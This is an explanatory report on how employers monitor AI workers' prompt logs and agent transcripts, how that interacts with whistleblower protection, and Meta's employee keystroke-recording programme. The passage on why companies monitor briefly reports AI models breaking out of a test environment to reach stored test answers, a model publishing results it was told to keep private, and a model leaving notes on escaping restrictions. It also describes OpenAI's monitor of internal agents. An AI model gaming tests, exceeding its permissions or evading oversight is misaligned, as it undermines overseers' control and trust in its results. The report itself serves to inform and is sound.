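# Monitoring of AI workers' model use, and whistleblower protection

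## Background: the workers, the records and the law

People who build, test and label AI systems do much of their work by typing to AI models, and whoever runs the model can keep a record of every exchange. Monitoring here means that an employer reads those records, by hand or with software. Whistleblower protection means the laws and company policies that protect insiders who report wrongdoing or danger at an organisation. The two subjects developed separately, but they overlap at AI companies because the records that help an employer catch a thief can also reveal which employee has started to worry about a safety problem.

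### The workers

AI companies directly employ researchers and engineers, whose numbers are small relative to the money involved but growing quickly. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and 5,300 on 30 September 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*, citing the company's securities filing. These employees train and test the models and write the software around them. Some can access the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, and anyone who copied them could run the model elsewhere.

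AI workers do a growing share of their work through the models themselves. Claude wrote 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September 2026, according to Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. OpenAI said its internal teams were by then running 3.1 workdays of agent effort for each workday of human labour, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI's research organization runs 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every one workday*. An agent is an AI model that carries out multi-step tasks with tools, such as running code or searching files. These figures don't measure the quality of the work, but they suggest that much of a researcher's day now leaves a trace in a model's records.

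Contract workers are far more numerous. They include agency staff, vendor staff, freelancers and anyone else who works for an AI company without being its employee. They write difficult questions, grade a model's answers and write the rubrics that others will use to grade them. Many find the work through a middleman. Mercor, one of the largest, pays 30,000 contractors a total of more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). About 80% of the people it took on in 2025 were in the United States, a company spokesperson told Fortune (2026). Some of them work ten hours a week and others forty or more. Mercor's chief executive puts its whole network at over 100,000 people, and a competitor, Surge AI, counts its gig workers in the hundreds of thousands, according to the Swedish business site Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att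 träna AI*. These are the companies' own figures, and not everyone in a network is working on a given day.

Pay varies as widely as hours. Dagens PS reports an average of $111 an hour on Mercor, where doctors and lawyers sign up, against $31 for AI trainers in general. The contract workers have only an indirect relationship with the company whose model they are improving. A freelancer may have an agreement only with the middleman, and that agreement usually includes its own secrecy terms. A communications specialist who described the work in Bianet's *Humans in the machine* would not give her real name because of the confidentiality clauses in her contract.

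Outside evaluators are independent organisations or researchers who assess the safety of a company's AI. Companies give some of them access to models or records. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR, which measures what AI models can do, had three weeks with OpenAI's GPT-5 before its public release. Others test publicly available models without an invitation. Both kinds depend on the company's permission. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), a study that California's governor requested, points out that companies' terms of service often prohibit independent safety research, so a researcher who finds a flaw risks losing the account or facing legal action. Some evaluators may soon work much closer to a company's staff. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*,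 reads Anthropic's October 2026 filing to mean that the company is willing to embed evaluators.

### Prompt logs

A prompt log is a stored record of what a person typed to an AI model, what the model answered, when, and from which account. If the model is an agent, the log may also include the files it opened and the commands it ran.

Companies have a sound security reason to keep such logs. Delaney and colleagues, working at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research organisation, listed what a developer should tell regulators about the risk from its own staff. The list includes whether the company logs all interactions with its internal models and whether it automatically searches the logs for unusual patterns of use (anomaly detection).

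Employers have been able to read office email for decades. Monitoring prompts differs from this mostly because of how people write them. The author of an email knows that the recipient may forward it, so she tidies it up first. People write prompts more as they would write in a notebook. They also have to be candid to get a good answer, which means including the code, the results and the suspicion behind the question.

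Suppose an engineer named Ines is checking the safety tests of her company's unreleased model and finds a blank column in the results table. She pastes the table into the company's AI assistant and asks whether she is misreading it. She asks what the missing test is for and sketches a smaller version that she could run herself. Then she asks how to raise the gap with her manager without sounding accusing, and whether someone can be fired for reporting such a gap to a regulator. If she had used only email, her employer would have one polite note to her manager. The assistant's log instead contains the model's scores, a research idea, a worry that she may drop by the afternoon and a question about the law, each with the time she entered it.

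Someone who reads that log a year later may not know that the worry came to nothing, or may mistake the legal question for a plan. The log could also help Ines as evidence of what she knew and when, but the company holds it, and she may have no copy.

### Internal deployment

Ines's model is in use inside the company, although no customer has seen it. This is usually called internal deployment, which *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines as making an AI system available only within the organisation that developed it. Internal deployment often comes before public release and sometimes replaces it. According to Delaney and colleagues, OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before launch. Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview internally from 24 February 2026, six weeks before announcing it, and then gave it only to a small set of cybersecurity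 partners.

The internal version of a model can be more dangerous than the one customers get. For research, companies often run "helpful-only" variants that have not been trained to refuse harmful requests. Kwon and Casper add that an internal system may have permission to read the company's private code, change experimental code or start a training run, none of which a public chatbot can do.

Outsiders have very little information about AI models that companies use only internally. Once a product is on sale, users complain about it, academics test it and journalists write about it, whether or not the company cooperates, but internal models don't get this scrutiny. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where government inspectors work on site and see monitoring data in real time. AI has no such inspectors. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to report on internal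 risks to a state office, but they can file those reports privately.

Two incidents that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 illustrate what can happen inside an AI company without the public knowing. Transformer, a news site that covers AI, describes both in *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why*. In one, models without their usual guardrails broke out of a closed test environment and into a database belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools, where the answers to the test were stored. In the other, an unreleased model ignored an instruction to keep its results private and posted them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. OpenAI took that model out of use until it had better safeguards, though no law required this. It also appears to have waited at least ten weeks before telling the public. A stranger who came across the post during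 that time would have had trouble working out what it was, while OpenAI's staff could have explained it.

An insider can still be wrong. Companies divide access by team, so an engineer may see an alarming result but not the follow-up that explains it. Ines's blank column might mean that nobody ran the test, or that another group ran it and filed the results elsewhere.

### Two interests that collide

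A company that builds powerful models has to guard them against insiders as well as outsiders. Delaney and colleagues describe three kinds of harm that an employee or contractor with privileged access could do: sabotaging the company's research, using an unrestricted model for something like a large cyberattack, or copying the weights. Copying the weights is especially hard to undo, because whoever holds the copy can remove the safeguards and the developer cannot recall it. Security specialists call this kind of risk the insider threat. Anthropic conceded in a February 2026 risk report, which Delaney and colleagues quote, that defending against sophisticated insiders would take more security investment than it had yet achieved. Companies also have ordinary commercial secrets to protect, and executives have some reason to fear that staff will leak them and call it whistleblowing.

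The public, however, has an interest in disclosure, because much of what AI companies promise about safety is voluntary. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* argues that whistleblowers are probably the only way for outsiders to learn whether a company keeps such promises. Whistleblowers often stay anonymous. *Anonymous Sources*, a page by AIWI, a group that campaigns for AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, covers 30 anonymous cases from March 2025 to February 2026, of which 16 concerned AI safety. AIWI selected the cases, so that share doesn't show how common such reports are. AIWI also says that the anonymous disclosures from that year outnumbered all the named cases it had documented across nearly a decade, and that people stay anonymous because they fear retaliation.

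Monitoring threatens that anonymity even when nobody intends it to. An engineer who is stealing secrets opens files outside her project, asks a model to summarise them and saves copies. An engineer who is gathering evidence for a regulator may do the same. Software that looks for unusual behaviour will flag both, and someone who works for the company then has to decide whether the engineer is stealing secrets or gathering evidence. How an employer should distinguish the two became a public argument in 2026, when OpenAI dismissed researchers over sensitive information.

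Protecting company secrets and reporting misconduct do conflict, but less than it first appears. A regulator can usually learn that a company skipped a test without receiving the model's weights or the recipe for making it. Bommasani and colleagues think companies can share even sensitive commercial information with a government at little risk, provided the government keeps it secure. Most of the named whistleblowers AIWI has studied went to their employer first. A company that listens at that stage may never face a leak, and this is the main argument campaigners make to executives.

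### Where the law starts

Employment in the United States is at will by default, meaning that either side may end a job at any time for any lawful reason. An employer does not have to show that an employee did anything wrong. Most OpenAI staff work on these terms, according to Transformer, and stand to lose large future payouts if the company dismisses them. IBTimes UK, reporting on Anthropic's filing, put the paper value of the company's outstanding stock options at about $98 billion on 30 June 2026, with only about half of that in options that the holders could already exercise. Options that have not yet vested ordinarily lapse when a job ends.

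Every protection is an exception to that default, made by a legislature or court for a particular reason. Congress has tended to write whistleblower laws one industry or scandal at a time, to protect investors after an accounting fraud or workers in a dangerous trade, and has never passed a general law for private companies. Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), a law firm's guide, therefore covers securities law and a Justice Department award programme separately. Bommasani and colleagues observe that government employees are better protected than private ones, but private companies build most of the leading models. Many existing laws also protect only reports of illegal conduct, and a company that releases a model in breach of its own safety policy may not have broken any law.

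The rules on workplace monitoring are similarly split among the federal Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986, some state statutes and the employment contract. In practice, much depends on who owns the account and what the employer has told its staff.

EU data protection law applies to information about any identifiable person, so it covers a prompt log tied to a named employee just as it covers a customer record. The employer needs a lawful ground for keeping the log and must respect purpose limitation, the rule that data collected for one purpose may not be freely used for another. A 2019 EU directive requires member states to protect whistleblowers in private companies as well as public bodies. The United Kingdom kept similar data protection rules when it left the EU, and its own whistleblowing statute dates from 1998. Most European countries also expect an employer to have a valid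 reason for dismissing someone.

Europe's protections are also limited. Employers there may monitor staff if they can justify it, and the whistleblower directive applies to breaches of EU law in listed fields, so it may not protect a worker who raises a concern about a danger that no rule forbids.

### Protected disclosure and retaliation

A protected disclosure is a report that is legally protected because of its subject, its recipient and the reporter's reasonable belief. Retaliation is dismissal, demotion or other harm that an employer does to someone because of such a report.

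Suppose Ines asks about the blank column, gets no answer, and concludes that her company skipped a test for whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. Suppose too that a law where she works protects employees who tell the state's attorney general about a serious danger to the public. She writes to the attorney general and describes what she saw. Her report is on a subject the law covers and goes to a recipient the law names, and the blank column and the lack of an answer give her reasonable grounds. If it later turns out that another team had run the test, she normally keeps her protection, because her belief was reasonable when she reported.

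She might lose her protection if one fact were different. If she had posted the same account on social media, she would not have reported to a recipient named in this law. If she had complained to the attorney general about the company's parking policy, the law would not cover the subject. If she had never looked at the table and was repeating a rumour, she would struggle to show a reasonable belief.

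Two months after the report, the company dismisses her. If it did so because she went to the attorney general, the dismissal is unlawful retaliation. The company says that it reviewed her prompt log, found that she had asked the assistant to summarise documents from a project that was not hers, and dismissed her for breaking the access rules. In an at-will state, that reason does not have to be a good one, as long as it is the real one. The case therefore depends on the company's motive, and the evidence of motive is mostly indirect: how soon after the report the company opened her log, whether it would have looked at all had she kept quiet, and what it did about colleagues who had summarised the same documents.

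## What an employer can see when staff use AI models

Ines's employer could read her questions because she typed them into the company's own assistant. If she had used ChatGPT instead, the company might still have seen them, depending on whose account and whose laptop she used. Her question about the blank column would have passed through the laptop, the browser, the company network and her account before reaching the provider's servers. Where the law allows, an employer can record the question at most of these points.

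### The laptop, the browser and the network

Many companies install data loss prevention software on work laptops that looks for sensitive text and tries to stop it from leaving the company. Microsoft sells a version in its Purview security suite. In Microsoft's example, it stops a Windows user from pasting credit card numbers into ChatGPT, or shows a warning that the user can override. Credit card numbers are easy to recognise, but the software would detect Ines's table of test results only if someone had set it up to recognise such tables.

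To see the text of a prompt, and not just an alert, an employer has to turn on a separate collection policy. According to Microsoft's guide to outside AI sites, investigators can then search prompts typed in the Edge browser to ChatGPT, Google Gemini, DeepSeek and the consumer version of Microsoft's Copilot. Purview puts the captured text in the employee's work mailbox. If Ines used her personal ChatGPT account in Edge and deleted the chat that evening, her employer could still have a copy.

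Network inspection also covers programs that run outside the browser. Encryption normally hides the content of web traffic from a company's network, but a company can configure the laptops it manages to send traffic through a checkpoint that decrypts and inspects it. In an example from Microsoft, an employee sends customer account numbers through Slack's desktop application, and the administrator can see what kind of sensitive data was sent and where.

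Microsoft's tools for reviewing staff communications replace usernames with pseudonyms by default, and only members of a group chosen by the employer can display the text of a captured prompt. Some employers record far more than AI use, as Meta did with a programme that captures how staff use their computers.

### Work accounts

If Ines signs in to ChatGPT with a work account, her employer can get a record of her use from OpenAI without installing software on her laptop. OpenAI's *Data access for your managed ChatGPT account* warns users that an administrator may be able to view, export, keep and delete their prompts, uploaded files and answers, and see details of their sign-ins and devices. On the Enterprise plan, only a workspace owner can grant permission to read messages, according to OpenAI's *Compliance API documentation*. Ordinary administrators can grant access to some other logs,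 such as sign-in records. Users can lock a chat with a PIN, but anyone with the owner's permission can still read it.

OpenAI holds these compliance logs for 30 days, but the employer can download them continuously and keep its copies for as long as it likes.

OpenAI changed its enterprise privacy terms on 28 May 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks the wording of such documents. Under the earlier terms, only users could view their own conversations. The new terms allow administrators to view, export and delete them. Since OpenAI had released a new system in March for exporting conversation logs, the change probably brought the terms into line with what employers could already do. If so, an employee who had read the old terms would have wrongly believed that their employer could not see their conversations.

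Claude's Enterprise plan keeps the record of users' activity separate from the content of their chats. The activity feed shows who signed in, started a chat or uploaded a file, and when. It goes back up to six years and contains no prompts or answers. Anthropic's *Compliance API FAQ* says that reading the text requires a different key, which only the organisation's owners can create. Anthropic keeps chats indefinitely unless an owner sets a shorter period of at least 30 days, according to its *Configure custom data retention controls for Enterprise plans*. Incognito chats don't appear in the user's history, but Anthropic's *Use incognito chats* warns that they do appear in the employer's exports.

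What happens when an employee deletes a chat depends on the provider:

- **Claude:** the employer can still see that the chat existed and when the employee deleted it, but cannot recover the text unless it had already made a copy.
- **Google Gemini:** Google (2026) extended its Vault archive in June so that employers can place a legal hold on Gemini chats. If an employee deletes a chat under a hold, it disappears from the employee's view and stays visible to Vault administrators. Employers can also switch off deletion and temporary chats altogether, according to Android Authority's *Google just made it harder to ditch the Gemini paper trail*.
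- **Microsoft 365 Copilot:** prompts and answers sit in a hidden folder of the user's mailbox, as davidrobbins (2026), in *Collecting Microsoft 365 Copilot Data with Microsoft Purview eDiscovery*, explained on Microsoft's security blog. Deleting a chat does not delete any "memory" that Copilot formed from it, so the user has to remove that separately.

When a prompt matches a search in Google Vault, the export also includes everything from the same conversation in the 12 hours before and after, according to Google's *Use Vault to search Gemini app*. Microsoft offers the same 12-hour window as an option. The window is meant to give context, since a single prompt can be misleading. But if Ines's company searched for the name of the missing test, it would also get her question about whether someone can be fired for reporting the gap.

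The provider may also keep its own records. Anthropic can keep a chat for up to two years if its automated systems flag it as a breach of the usage policy. Its reviewers sometimes open customers' content, and some customers who build directly on its models get a log of this access. The log does not cover Claude Enterprise, according to Anthropic's *Access Transparency*.

### Agent transcripts

Transcripts from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, contain the employee's instructions, Claude's replies, the commands it ran and the text of files it read. By default, the employer gets the first 10,000 bytes of each result (several pages of text) and can ask for more. If an employee asks Claude to read a results file, much of the file is recorded under their name, whereas opening it in an ordinary editor leaves no record in the transcript.

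Anthropic captures sessions on a user's machine as they reach its servers, so the employer's export misses anything that happens only on the machine. The export also leaves out the model's private reasoning and sessions that run through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services.

OpenAI records similar detail when ChatGPT searches a company's files. A sample entry in OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* (2026) contains the user's email address, the time to a fraction of a second, and the request "List recent architecture decisions". A matching entry lists the titles and links of the two documents returned. OpenAI aims to deliver nearly all such records to the employer within half an hour.

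Few employers read all this by hand. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Compliance API integrations* lists dozens of security products that can analyse the records. One of them, Above Security, offers automated investigations of how people use Claude. Another, Dash Security, tries to infer a user's intent from the conversation, which its makers say separates real threats from harmless activity. This is a sales claim, and intent is hard to infer from text, as with Ines's legal question.

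### Accounts and devices compared

An AI company's staff may use all four of the arrangements below in a single day.

| Where the prompt goes | Who can read it | How long it lasts | What the employer can export |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise account | People the account's owner authorises, and sometimes the provider's reviewers | As long as the employer chooses, above the provider's minimum | Prompts, answers, files and many agent transcripts |
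| Personal account on a work laptop | The provider, plus the employer's security staff if their software captures the text | The provider's schedule, and separately the employer's | Whatever its own software captured |
| Personal account on a personal phone | The provider | The provider's schedule | Normally nothing |
| The company's own internal model | Whoever the company authorises | As long as the company chooses | Anything it chose to record |

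A personal account on a personal phone gives the most privacy, with some exceptions. If the phone runs the employer's management software, its privacy may be closer to that of a work laptop. OpenAI's privacy policy, as quoted by ConductAtlas, allows OpenAI to tell an employer that someone has opened an account with a work email address. An employer that claims its web domain may later take over management of such an account and gain access to its data.

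Ines could safely ask a general question about employment law from her own phone. But if she pasted in the results table, she would be moving confidential data out of the company, and her employer could treat that as a leak whatever her reason.

When staff use an internal model, their employer is also the provider. So no outside company sets a minimum or maximum period for keeping the log, and no contract between a provider and a customer defines who may read it. California's SB 53 requires reports on internal risks, but Transformer points out that the law sets no minimum standard for the safety practices described in those reports.

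### Why AI companies monitor

In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted a former Google employee of stealing thousands of pages about the company's AI technology for China, according to a Reuters report that NDTV carried. Reuters also reported that OpenAI staff had complained for years that security was too loose. OpenAI kept most of its code in one shared repository, so anyone with access could see details of many projects unrelated to their work. The repository's size used to offer some protection because a thief would have struggled to find anything in it, but an agent can now search it quickly. OpenAI replied that it keeps its most sensitive work separate under strict controls, and that the shared repository does not contain the model weights.

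In October 2026 federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer and charged him with hiding an audio recorder in toilet paper in an executive conference room. According to a court filing that Reuters described, the engineer, a Saudi national, also allegedly used an AI tool meant for OpenAI's employees to find internal documents about executives visiting Saudi Arabia and to learn which OpenAI officials were likely to meet Saudi ministers. The filing describes regular contact with a Saudi royal who wanted to recruit him for a new AI venture. He has pleaded not guilty, the Chinese news site Ifeng reported in November.

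The filing is specific about the searches, which suggests that investigators had records from the tool. If the allegations are true, the records helped show what the engineer was looking for. They would have been much less useful as a warning, because an employee helping to plan an executive's trip might have asked the same questions.

Companies also monitor to catch people who misuse models without safeguards. Anthropic gave roughly 50,000 contract workers access to models with the filters against biological and chemical weapons switched off, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Outside vendors had vetted these workers, but Anthropic conceded that many vendors could not have screened out even the less capable kind of attacker. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the system that flagged suspicious chats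 for review, so Anthropic had no working system for noticing dangerous requests across 133 million exchanges. It still had the raw transcripts, and later used one of its models to go through the workers' messages.

Employers need to supervise AI agents as well as staff. Transformer relayed a Reuters report that an OpenAI model used inside the company left notes, apparently for later versions of itself, on how agents could escape the company's restrictions. OpenAI runs a monitor that reviews its internal coding agents for such behaviour. According to IT Brief UK, the monitor covered tens of millions of sessions over five months and raised about 1,000 moderate alerts, many of them caused by staff deliberately testing the system. It raised no alerts at the highest level. OpenAI says the monitor caught every incident that employees reported separately, as well as others they had not reported.

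OpenAI designed this monitor to watch the agents, but a session also contains the instructions of the employee who ran it. Alerts go to a safety team and to the team that investigates security incidents, which would also be the natural team to investigate an employee. An employer could separate monitoring agents from investigating employees by limiting what reviewers may do with what they learn about a colleague.

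Anthropic describes extensive monitoring, but its coverage is incomplete. One of its risk reports has separate entries for automatic after-the-fact review of employees' Claude Code sessions, monitoring of proposed code changes, and security monitoring. rud.is (2026), a personal site that examined the company's August risk report from a security perspective, notes that the after-the-fact review does not cover all employees or all use of sensitive computing clusters. In one incident involving a bypassed permission, Anthropic could not confirm part of its account because it had no monitoring record to check.

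### Searching for a leaker

In February 2026 The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's security team also uses a "special version" of ChatGPT to look for employees who talk to journalists, citing one person familiar with the matter. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*, when a news story about the company appears, the team gives the text to the tool, which can search internal documents and employees' Slack messages and email. The tool finds files or channels that contain the published information, shows who had access to them and suggests possible sources.

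It is unclear whether this version of ChatGPT has ever identified a leaker. The Decoder reports no error rate and doesn't know what makes the version special. OpenAI engineers had publicly described a data-analysis agent that can draw on Slack messages and internal documents, and The Decoder suspects the two are linked.

A list of everyone who had access to leaked information will usually include many innocent people. Suppose one employee leaks a story, and 120 people could open the files containing the leaked facts. Even if the leaker is certainly one of those 120, the other 119 did nothing wrong.

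The company then searches the prompt logs of those 120 people for suspicious activity, such as asking an assistant to summarise the leaked files. If the search flags 90% of leakers and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else, which would be a good result for software of this kind, it will flag about six innocent people and have a 90% chance of flagging the leaker. The chance that a flagged person is the leaker is 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 5.95), or about 13%. If there is also a 30% chance that the source was never on the list, perhaps because someone repeated the news over lunch, the figure falls below 10%.

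The method works better when few people could be the source, as when a story contains a detail that only four people knew, or when one person leaks repeatedly and few others had access to every leaked document. Restricting access beforehand also shortens the list of suspects. But innocent employees are unlikely to face an equal risk of being wrongly suspected, because a search for suspicious signs is more likely to pick out someone like Ines than a colleague who never asked about a missing test.

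### Aggregated analysis

A company can learn a lot from prompt logs without examining individuals. For example, Anthropic studied how its own engineers use Claude by combining a survey and interviews with an aggregated analysis of Claude Code transcripts. This design suits questions such as which tasks people give the model and where it fails them, because the answers come from patterns across many people.

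In a 2026 Anthropic pilot, for example, software sampled chats from the company's consumer plans over a fixed period and sorted them into clusters. Anthropic staff reviewed every cluster by hand for quality and privacy risks to users before outside researchers received any results. For Claude Code, the sample included only consumers who had agreed to let Anthropic use their data to improve its models.

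The method is harder to apply inside a company. A cluster drawn from millions of customers hides any one of them, whereas colleagues might easily recognise the only person on a five-person team who asks about a particular experiment. An employer can avoid this by not reporting on small groups. But unless the company also deletes the original transcripts or restricts who may open them, a manager who dislikes a pattern in the results can find out who was behind it.

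## Meta's recording of staff computer use, and what monitoring does to workers

Anthropic's study of its engineers used records that their work had already produced. Meta went further in April 2026, when it began recording how its American staff used their computers so that it could train AI models on the recordings.

### The launch

Meta called the programme the Model Capability Initiative (MCI). Software on work laptops captured mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes and took occasional screenshots, according to a Reuters report in Profit's *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026). It ran only on an approved list of more than 200 applications and websites. The list included Gmail, Google Chat, a code editor and Metamate, Meta's internal AI assistant, according to Entrepreneur's *‘This Makes Me Super Uncomfortable’*. A worker's questions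 to Metamate could therefore end up in the training data as well as in any log the assistant kept.

The programme covered employees and contract workers, but not their phones. A pop-up asked staff to enable the tool, but they couldn't refuse. When one of them asked how to opt out, Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, replied that nobody could on a work laptop.

Meta wanted the recordings because its models were good at coding and research but clumsy with dropdown menus and keyboard shortcuts. The internet has many finished documents but few recordings of people making them. Bosworth's longer-term aim was for agents to do most of the work while staff direct and correct them. Other companies also want data from real work. Roytburg (2026), in *Meta will start tracking employees’ screens and keystrokes to train AI tools*, mentions a report that OpenAI had asked contract workers to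 upload work from their previous jobs, with the confidential parts removed.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told a staff meeting on 30 April that the company was recording employees instead of contractors because models learn from watching smart people. He said Meta's staff were on average much more intelligent than the contractors it could hire. A recording of the meeting leaked in May.

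The company promised to use the data only for training models and never for performance reviews. It said it had safeguards for sensitive content but didn't explain what they excluded. Staff pressed Bosworth on this, and Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* reproduces some of his answers. When asked about personal messages in Gmail, he suggested that worried staff avoid checking personal email at work. He said the project had completed a privacy review of "the usual kind". When a colleague worried about the recordings leaking, he called them "tightly controlled data", according to Mint's *‘Eye of Sauron’, ‘super uncomfortable’*.

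Meta was also about to lay off 10% of its workforce, roughly 8,000 people, starting on 20 May. Many employees concluded that they were training their replacements, and Bosworth's description of the future did little to reassure them.

### From security records to training data

Meta presented MCI as an extension of the monitoring it already did on company machines. Ifeoma Ajunwa, a law professor at Yale, told Reuters that employers had historically used computer logging and screenshots to look for misconduct or time-wasting. She said logging keystrokes went further and subjected office workers to a degree of real-time surveillance that only delivery drivers and gig workers had previously experienced.

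The change of purpose matters because the usual argument for monitoring depends on security. A company that records file access to catch a thief has to record everyone's, since it doesn't know in advance who the thief will be. But it can leave nearly all the records unread, let a few investigators open the rest, and delete them after a few months. Workers who have done nothing wrong can reasonably hope that nobody will ever read their records.

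For training, by contrast, the company uses the records of employees it doesn't suspect of anything, because the model needs to learn from ordinary work. Engineers have to copy the data, convert it into other formats and give it to research teams, and each step adds people and places that need access controls. A trained model may also retain some of what it learned from the recordings after the company deletes them.

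Compulsion is also harder to justify for collecting training data than for security monitoring. Voluntary security monitoring would be nearly useless because a thief would decline it, but a model can learn to use a dropdown menu from volunteers. Meta might have struggled to find enough volunteers, or their work might have differed from everyone else's. But it could have tested this before denying staff the right to opt out, and it has since said that MCI would be optional if it came back.

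One employee analysed MCI's log files with Claude and concluded that Meta had attached the tool to its existing data security software. According to a Reuters report in Allwork.Space's *Meta’s AI Click-Tracking Tool Collects More Employee Data Than Initially Disclosed* (2026), she said this gave MCI access to code changes, web addresses, copied text and the times when a computer woke or slept, and that MCI stored this data unencrypted. Other employees replicated the analysis. A Meta spokesperson called her conclusions "fundamentally inaccurate" but would not discuss the specific claims, and her post about the analysis later disappeared from the internal site.

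### Why only the United States

Platformer says Meta limited the tracking to the United States because European privacy law and worker protections prevent tracking of this kind. Valerio De Stefano, a professor of labour law at York University in Toronto, told Reuters that European law would probably prohibit it. This explains why Meta excluded its European staff, but not why it excluded staff in countries such as India or Singapore.

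The restriction applied to laptops, so foreign employees could still appear in the data. If someone in Dublin emailed a colleague in California, MCI could capture the message on the colleague's screen. Meta acknowledged this in a question-and-answer document for staff. It also said it would separate the recordings from identifying details, so it could not look up or delete any one person's data.

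Separating the data from names makes it harder for managers to use it in performance reviews, but it also means workers cannot have something they regret typing removed. It only partly hides their identities, because a screenshot of a message may contain the worker's name. A lawyer at the privacy group NOYB told Reuters that the programme could also fail the European test of purpose limitation.

### Protest and concessions

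On 12 May employees in at least five of Meta's American offices put up flyers in meeting rooms, on vending machines and in toilets, calling the company an "Employee Data Extraction Factory". The flyers pointed to a petition and cited the National Labor Relations Act, the main federal law on workers' right to organise, according to The Next Web's *Meta employees protest new mouse-tracking software days before mass layoffs* (2026). Citing the act does not establish that it protected the employees.

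The *Petition Against Meta's Model Capability Initiative* asked Meta to stop collecting computer-use data for AI training from employees, contract workers and interns. Its organisers said that they had asked for a completed privacy review but nobody had shown them one, and that the company had let executives opt out. They warned that the software would inevitably pick up social security numbers and health information, and that collecting so much data in one place would risk a breach.

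More than 1,800 people eventually signed, many with their full name and job title. That is about 2% of the 78,865 people Meta employed before the layoffs, but a larger share of the American staff MCI covered. The number probably understates the opposition, since signing meant publicly criticising the company while it was choosing whom to dismiss. But the petition doesn't measure how many staff had no objection.

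Meta made concessions in June, letting staff pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time and ask for an exemption from the whole programme, according to Entrepreneur's *Meta Moves Forward With Its Controversial Plan to Track Employees*. In its memo, the company cited complaints about personal data, battery life and control over when the recording happened. Some staff had also found that MCI used up a month's home internet allowance within days.

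A pause helps when a worker knows beforehand that a task is sensitive, as with booking a medical appointment. It helps someone like Ines less, because her question about the blank column became sensitive only after she had asked it. The organisers rejected the changes and demanded that Meta scrap the programme.

### The exposure

The breach that the petition had warned about happened inside Meta within weeks. An employee discovered that other staff could access the recorded data. Outlook Business, citing Reuters, reports that the employee made the discovery on 18 June and that a first attempt to fix the problem failed.

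Meta said in a security notice on Monday 22 June that 45,000 database tables of employee data had been exposed. Documents seen by WIRED listed "full prompts and transcriptions, private conversations, people and performance data" among the contents (*Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program*). Meta rated the incident SEV 2, on a scale where SEV 0 is the worst, according to TechSpot's *Meta hits pause on AI training project* (2026). The company suspended the tracking programme and said it had no indication that any employee had improperly accessed the data.

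Bosworth conceded that Meta had not implemented MCI to the standards in its own privacy review. In July he said that the data, in a transformed state, had "landed someplace that it shouldn't have landed internally", according to The Next Web's *Meta CTO says employee-tracking data landed ‘where it wasn’t supposed to go’*. Such failures are to be expected when many teams have to process the same records. This one also shows the weakness of promising to limit how data will be used. Meta may have meant it when it ruled out using the recordings in performance reviews, but a manager who found the open tables could have read them without the company's permission.

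The prompts are the most troubling item on the list. If Ines had worked at Meta and asked Metamate whether she could be fired for reporting a safety gap, the colleagues she was worried about might have been able to read her question. That would be worse for her than a log that only a few security staff could open.

Meta has not explained what it did with the data. A manager said in July that the company had not used the data to train its latest models, while Bosworth told a staff meeting that month that it had been more useful than expected, according to NDTV's *Meta Was Collecting Employee Data To Train Its AI*. Both could be true if researchers used the data for tests or for a later model. In a leaked recording from July, Bosworth said the campaign against MCI had made the company worse. The programme was still suspended two months after Meta halted it, according to Business Standard's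 *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026), though Meta said it had not cancelled MCI permanently.

### What monitoring does to performance and stress

The anger at Meta is weak evidence of how monitoring affects people who put up with it. Psychologists have studied these effects for decades, mostly by comparing monitored workers with unmonitored ones, and two teams have pooled the results.

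*A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Electronic Performance Monitoring on Work Outcomes* (Ravid and colleagues, 2023) combined 94 independent samples with 23,461 participants. It found no evidence that monitoring improves performance. The correlation was −0.01, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Monitored people reported more stress, with a correlation of 0.11, whatever form the monitoring took. Attitudes were better where employers monitored more openly and less invasively.

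Siegel, König and Lazar (2022) pooled 70 samples in *The Impact of Electronic Monitoring on Employees' Job Satisfaction, Stress, Performance, and Counterproductive Work Behavior*. Their estimates for performance and stress matched the other team's. They also found slightly lower job satisfaction (−0.10) and slightly more counterproductive behaviour (0.09), such as deliberately working slowly or breaking rules. The two teams drew on much of the same literature, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

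A correlation of 0.11 is small. If half of a large workforce were monitored and stress followed a bell curve in both halves, a randomly chosen monitored worker would be more stressed than a randomly chosen unmonitored one about 56 times in 100, compared with 50 if monitoring made no difference. Most people would barely notice the change, though it could add up across tens of thousands of staff.

The near-zero effect on performance is an average, and it may hide gains in some jobs and losses in others. Bernstein (2012), in *The Transparency Paradox*, found one such loss at a huge mobile phone plant in southern China, where researchers working undercover on the production lines saw workers hiding their faster methods whenever managers could see them. When he put curtains around some of the lines, their output rose by about 10 to 15%. The workers had wanted to try things without having to explain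 them.

### Whether people who know they are watched ask less

If monitoring deters a worker with a safety concern from typing a question, that may matter more than its effect on her stress or output. The best-known evidence of such deterrence comes from June 2013, when Edward Snowden's disclosures about American intelligence agencies suddenly made millions of people aware that the government might be watching what they did online.

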